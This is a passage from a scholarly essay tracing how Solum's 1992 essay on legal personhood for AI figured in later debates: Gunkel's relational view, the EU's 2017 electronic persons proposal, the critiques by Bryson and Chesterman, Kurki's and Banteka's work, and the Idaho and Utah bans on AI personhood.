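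A more basic disagreement came up in the comments on the symposium's announcement, where Chopra told a critic that he would not treat human intentionality and morality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order". The critic, who had not yet read the book, quoted this remark in a 2012 post on the blog Ratio Juris, *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"*, and rejected any transfer of concepts such as consciousness and moral agency from humans and animals to machines.

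Lawyers can accept the agency proposal without settling this dispute. Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an AI's acts through agency achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals without giving the AI any moral standing.

### Gunkel and the relational view

The American philosopher David Gunkel relies much less on Solum. His first book on the subject, *The Machine Question* (2012), is about whether machines can be responsible for what they do and whether people owe them moral consideration. *The Machine Question, Gunkel* (2022), a reader's notes on the book, records the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's remark that there are false questions as well as false solutions. So Gunkel is more interested in how people decide who counts morally than in whether a given machine qualifies.

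In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should. According to Critical Playground's *robot rights*, he takes this from David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Some people think that robots cannot have rights and therefore should not, and others that they can and therefore should. It is also possible to answer yes to one question and no to the other. Gunkel places Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, among those who think that robots could have rights but should not. Kate Darling, a researcher on human–robot interaction, represents the view that robots should have some protection even though they lack what rights normally require.

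Solum had combined the two questions, since he took legal personhood to depend on which rights and duties something can and should have. He also moved from fact to value when he treated an AI's behaviour and inner processes as reasons to recognise it as a person. He knew of reasons like Darling's, which do not depend on what the AI is, but set them aside.

Gunkel himself holds that moral status arises from relations, not from inner properties. He objects to relying on properties because philosophers disagree about which one matters and how to define it, and because nobody can directly observe consciousness in another being. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* identifies the book's final chapter as his major contribution. In that chapter, Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethical responsibility begins in a face-to-face encounter with another. On this view,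 we respond to the other before asking what it is, so a robot could matter morally even if nobody had shown that it was conscious.

Solum shared some of these doubts about inner properties. But he used them to show that nobody could yet rule out personhood for AIs, and he still expected the answer to depend on those properties. If scientists proved that an AI only imitated consciousness, Solum would probably deny it personhood, while Gunkel would not necessarily do so. Chopra and White are somewhere between the two, given their doubts about internal architecture and their discussion of relationships.

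The resemblance is not evidence that Gunkel took anything from Solum. Gunkel draws the main ideas of *Robot Rights* from Hume and Levinas. He could use the 1992 essay as an early example of the search for the right property, but the book's argument would be the same without it.

In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel attacks the assumption that everything must be either a person or a thing. One chapter criticises proposals to give robots the status of slaves, whom Roman law treated as something between the two. This criticism is awkward for Chopra and White, who had used the Roman slave to show that agency does not require personhood. They needed the example only to prove a point about contracts, and a shopping program that feels nothing is not wronged by the comparison. The comparison would be harder to defend for an AI with a serious claim to rights, and their 2004 paper discusses the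 abolition of slavery in that context.

Gunkel has debated personhood in print with Jordan Wales, who approaches it from theology and psychology. Gunkel and Wales (2021) describe their subject as "apparently personal" AI, and critics of the relational view tend to see that appearance as the problem. *Tool or Colleague?*, which does not single out Gunkel, argues that people easily project a mind onto a machine that produces conversation, and that the words they use to describe it strengthen the illusion. If so, people's responses to a robot are poor evidence of what they owe it.

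The history of slavery raises a further difficulty, because many slave owners had close daily relations with the people they enslaved and still denied them rights. Chopra and White noted that the arguments for abolition all rested on the fundamental equality of human beings, which is a claim about what people are. A follower of Levinas can reply that the slave made a moral demand on the owner whether or not the owner recognised it. But then something other than the owner's response must explain why a slave makes this demand and a hammer does not, and it is hard to say what without returning to their properties.

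## What part did the essay play in the debate over electronic persons?

There is no evidence that Solum's essay influenced the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons. Scholars cited the essay much more often after the proposal, but this does not show that legislators had read it. One prominent reply to the Parliament did not mention Solum. Other scholars used his definitions and his list of objections, usually without discussing his conclusions.

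### What the Parliament asked for

In January 2015 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI. Two years later the committee put forward a motion, which the Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 as a resolution called Civil Law Rules on Robotics. The resolution was a non-binding request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. It also included ideas such as a register of "smart robots" and public funding to study the social effects of robotics.

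In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider several legal solutions when it assessed the impact of any future law on robots. One was to create, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties. The committee had gone further in its motion, stating that robots' autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient and that it was increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. The adopted text only raised the question of whether those rules were enough.

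The passages that later writers quote from the resolution do not mention Solum. Chesterman (2020) discusses both the resolution and the essay in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* but does not connect them. The Parliament's reasoning also differed from Solum's. It treated compensation as the main reason to create the new status, while Solum treated an AI's inability to pay compensation as an objection to making it a trustee, which he answered by pointing to insurance.

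In April 2018 hundreds of AI experts from across Europe wrote in an open letter to the Commission that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, "whatever the legal status model". One concern was that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights. Chesterman suspects that this concern is an example of the "android fallacy", the tendency to see machines as more human than they are, because a legal system need not give robots every human right.

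In April 2020 a draft report before the Parliament's legal affairs committee, on AI and intellectual property, opposed giving AI any kind of legal personality. It proposed that the person who lawfully prepares and publishes an AI-generated work should own the rights. The report was only a draft on a narrower subject, so it doesn't prove that the Parliament had given up the 2017 idea of electronic persons, but that idea did not become law. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that no court or jurisdiction has recognised an AI as a person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but never released documents to confirm it.

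### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's reply

Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), though they accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person.

Bryson and her co-authors began with two conditions from S. M. Solaiman, who had compared robots with corporations, idols and chimpanzees in the same journal that year. Solaiman held that a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and must be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans. Bryson and her co-authors doubted that anyone could design a robot to meet the second condition. But Solaiman's conditions fit badly with some of their own examples of legal persons. One was New Zealand's Whanganui River, which cannot know its rights or be punished.

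They started from the claim that legal personality is a fiction. A legal system decides what to treat as a person, whatever the thing is really like. They compared this to a television series, where it can be true that a character has three dragons although no dragons exist. The fiction of the corporate person is useful because it lets a company make contracts that others can enforce. So the nature of law doesn't rule out electronic persons, and the question is whether they would serve the law's purposes.

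They also argued that legal personality is divisible. Children and adults have different rights, and American corporations have most constitutional rights but not the right against self-incrimination. In the 1940s the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, even though it did not have all the rights and duties of a state. A law that simply declared robots to be persons would therefore leave courts to work out which rights and duties robots had, so legislators would need to specify them.

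Finally, they pointed out that legal rights and duties may have no effect in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, but nature cannot go to court, so the constitution allows anyone in the country to sue on its behalf. In 2011 residents used this rule to stop a provincial government from widening a road that was damaging a watershed. Duties also need a procedure for enforcing them. More than fifty years passed before it was clear that the United Nations could be legally responsible for its breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue an international organisation.

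Bryson and her co-authors weighed the possible moral gains against these difficulties. They thought that no robot of the time could consistently meet any plausible test for having moral rights, and that nobody was obliged to build one that could. They suggested that governments might ban humanlike AI, or confine it to small-scale work by individuals. They also thought the law should prefer humans if equally weighty moral rights of humans and robots ever conflicted, and admitted that this was speciesism. Solum had been less comfortable with such a preference.

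Neither their article nor its references mention Solum. Their survey of earlier work names Peter Asaro, Bert-Jaap Koops and his colleagues, and Solaiman. Yet they covered much of the same ground as Solum. Like him, they defined a legal person as a subject of rights and duties, but they took the definition from a 1928 article by Bryant Smith rather than from Gray, Solum's source. They also separated legal from moral personhood and discussed corporations at length. Lawyers had used these ideas for decades before Solum's 1992 essay, so the overlap is not evidence of influence.

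### Can insurance solve the accountability problem?

Bryson and her co-authors worried most about two kinds of legal person, those that are "accountable but unfunded" and those that have money but that nobody can hold to account. Their example of the second kind was the United Nations, which is well funded but hard to sue. Their example of the first was the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up and then used to try to corner the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that they could not, because their contracts were with the council. The case is a good warning about unfunded legal persons, although the council was hardly accountable either, since the creditors could not sue it in an English court.

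Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors expected courts to have more trouble doing this with a new kind of legal person. There might also be nobody still giving the robot instructions. They considered requiring a robot's makers to put money into an account for it, but the money could run out. A court can jail an insolvent human or demand an apology, but neither would mean much for a robot.

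They did not consider Solum's answer that the AI could insure itself, and mentioned insurance only for natural disasters such as floods and fires. To test his answer, suppose that a company's warehouse robot starts a fire and causes €5 million of damage to a neighbouring business. The robot has €2 million of insurance, which pays out whether or not anyone was at fault. If the robot is an electronic person, it also has €500,000 of its own and is liable for the fire without proof of fault. The company has enough money to pay for all the damage if a court finds it at fault. The table shows how much the neighbour would recover.

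| Legal arrangement | If the neighbour can prove the company's fault | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company can be liable, and the robot is uninsured | €5 million | Nothing |
| Only the company can be liable, and the robot is insured | €5 million | €2 million |
| Only the robot is liable, as an electronic person | €2.5 million | €2.5 million |
| The robot is liable first, and the company pays the rest if at fault | €5 million | €2.5 million |

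If the robot replaces the company as the party responsible, the neighbour may lose €2.5 million that the company would otherwise have to pay. Bryson and her co-authors predicted this abuse. Solum's reply about insurance does not prevent it, because a policy pays only up to its limit. Companies would also have a reason to give their robots as little money and cover as the law allowed. Ordinary companies create a similar risk, since shareholders normally lose only what they have invested. As Chesterman notes, the law accepts this risk to encourage investment.

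The Parliament worried about cases in which nobody can trace the damage to a human's fault. In such cases, the neighbour does better with an electronic person than with an uninsured robot. But insurance provides most of that benefit without any new kind of person, and personhood adds only the €500,000 in the robot's account. Chesterman similarly says that paying victims from a central fund would be more like compulsory insurance, and that the robot's personality would be "a mere formality". He also thinks writers often exaggerate the gaps in existing liability law.

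This argument is strong against the Parliament's proposal but weaker against Solum's. His AI had to be a legal person to serve as a trustee, because a trustee holds title to the trust's property, and he raised insurance only to answer an objection. Still, his answer needs a further safeguard, such as a high minimum level of cover or a rule that the owner pays whatever the insurance does not.

Bryson and her co-authors concluded that the drawbacks of electronic persons would outweigh the moral gains, and that purely synthetic entities should never become persons "either in law or fact". Their argument supports caution better than it supports a permanent ban. They had conceded that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account, and their point that legal personhood is divisible suggests a narrower status with strict conditions.

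### Chesterman and the Turing Test

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, calls Solum's article "seminal" but cites it only once. He says that discussions of legal personality for AI have commonly invoked the Turing Test since the article was published, although computer scientists no longer treat the test as a serious measure of AI.

His main criticism is that supporters of AI personality confuse two kinds of argument for it. They usually argue that legal personality would be useful for AI, as it is for corporations. But many of them also assume that an AI that seems human deserves the status of a human, an assumption the Turing Test encourages. The usefulness of legal personality for corporations is no reason to think that a machine deserves rights, nor does a machine's resemblance to a human make it useful to let people sue the machine.

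This may be fair to much of the later literature, but it does not describe Solum's essay well. Solum had separated the same two questions by giving each its own case, and he did not require his trustee to pass Turing's test. Chesterman's distinction is therefore close to one Solum had already drawn, but Chesterman does not credit Solum with it or dispute Solum's version. By the standard used here, his reference is closer to a passing citation than a substantive use.

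Chesterman also describes a real case resembling Solum's trustee scenario. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm was reported to have appointed a program called Vital to its board of directors. Vital held no office under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later admitted that the firm had treated it only as a board member with observer status. The arrangement was more like a human trustee taking a program's advice than a program serving as trustee.

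He concludes that most legal systems could create AI persons but that nobody has shown that they should. AI systems vary so much that it is hard to say which would qualify, and existing law can hold users, owners or manufacturers responsible. He allows that this may change if synthetic beings with moral worth comparable to that of humans ever emerge.

### What makes something a legal person?

Visa Kurki's *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) challenges Gray's view, which Solum had adopted, that a legal person is simply a subject of rights and duties. According to Liebman, who describes Kurki's theory as the leading alternative, the objection starts from what rights are. If rights protect choices, infants have none, although the law treats them as persons. Animals already have rights under the laws against cruelty if rights instead protect interests, but courts say that animals are not persons.

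Kurki proposes instead that legal personhood is a bundle of separate features. Some are active, such as being able to make contracts or being liable for harm. Others are passive, such as protection of one's life and liberty, the ability to own property, and not being property oneself. An entity can be a person without having every feature, but no single feature is enough, and there is no exact border between persons and nonpersons.

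Kurki's theory fits Solum's two cases fairly well. Solum's trustee needs mostly active features and the ability to hold property, and it might serve as trustee while still owned by someone. His constitutional claimant seeks passive features, above all the status of not being property. Solum had already said that different legal persons can have different sets of rights and duties, so Kurki's theory changes his starting definition more than his conclusions. Like Solum, Kurki accepts that the answers could change. Chesterman quotes Kurki as writing that many questions about AI personality would need reconsidering if some AIs became sentient.

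Nadia Banteka tested theories of personhood against court decisions. For *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), she searched American case law since 1809 for disputes over whether an artificial entity, such as a company or a public body, was a legal person. She left out cases about fetuses and abortion because courts decide those on different grounds. She found 53 decisions, ten from the US Supreme Court, and sorted the courts' reasons into 32 categories.

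The most common reason, which came up in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. The right to sue and be sued came up in 40%, and the possibility of reading the entity into a statute that did not name it in 15%. Courts hardly ever discussed the qualities that interest philosophers. Autonomy appeared in 2% of the cases, and intelligence and awareness were almost absent. Banteka also found that some courts reasoned in a circle, calling an entity a person because it could sue, although the ability to sue usually comes from being a person.

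Banteka made more use of Solum than Chesterman did. She adopted his name for the missing-something argument and most of his list of the qualities that an AI might lack. She also retold the debate between Turing and Searle. She cited Solum among scholars who had considered giving AI legal personhood so that it could be responsible for harm, although that was not his purpose in considering it.

She concluded that the case law prevents courts from treating AIs as persons and should make legislators hesitate. Her conclusion about courts is reasonable, because no statute covers AI and an AI, unlike a company, is not a group of people. Her advice to legislators is harder to defend. If courts mostly look for a statute, a legislature that wanted AI persons could pass one. Her figures also have little bearing on Solum's constitutional claimant. Nobody asks whether a railway company is conscious, so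 we can't infer from the courts' silence on consciousness what they would do with an AI that claimed to be conscious.

### The American laws against AI personhood

While scholars were debating whether to create AI persons, two American states forbade it. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5. Utah followed in 2024, with votes of 58 to 11 and 19 to 6. Its law forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. It also covers a longer list of other things than Idaho's law, including weather and "an astronomical object".

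Liebman studied the hearings and floor debates. He directs an animal law programme and strongly opposes both laws, so his account of the sponsors' motives comes from a critic. He shows that the sponsors were thinking mainly about animals and the environment. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said that the agriculture industry had raised the matter with her. She conceded that nobody in Idaho was trying to win personhood for nonhumans and called her bill "proactive". Her example involving machines was a planned Houston brothel staffed by robots, which she said were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone in Houston had proposed such rights. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, got the idea from a constituent and then looked up personhood on Google.

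None of the sponsors' reasons that Liebman reports refers to legal scholarship, by Solum or anyone else. The drafting also suggests that the sponsors had little contact with it. Nichols's first version denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", and she had to amend it so that it would not threaten the status of humans and corporations. When a senator asked why corporations could be persons if other nonhumans could not, Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations.

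The exception for corporations may matter for AI. Chesterman describes Shawn Bayern's proposal to use American company law to put an AI in control of a company with no human members. A person would set up the company, add the AI as a member and then resign. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. If it worked, however, the company would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of such companies.

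Solum's AI could not serve as trustee in its own name under either law. Utah's law defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person, which is close to the definition Solum took from Gray. That definition was standard among lawyers long before Solum used it, so the resemblance is not evidence that the drafters had read his essay.
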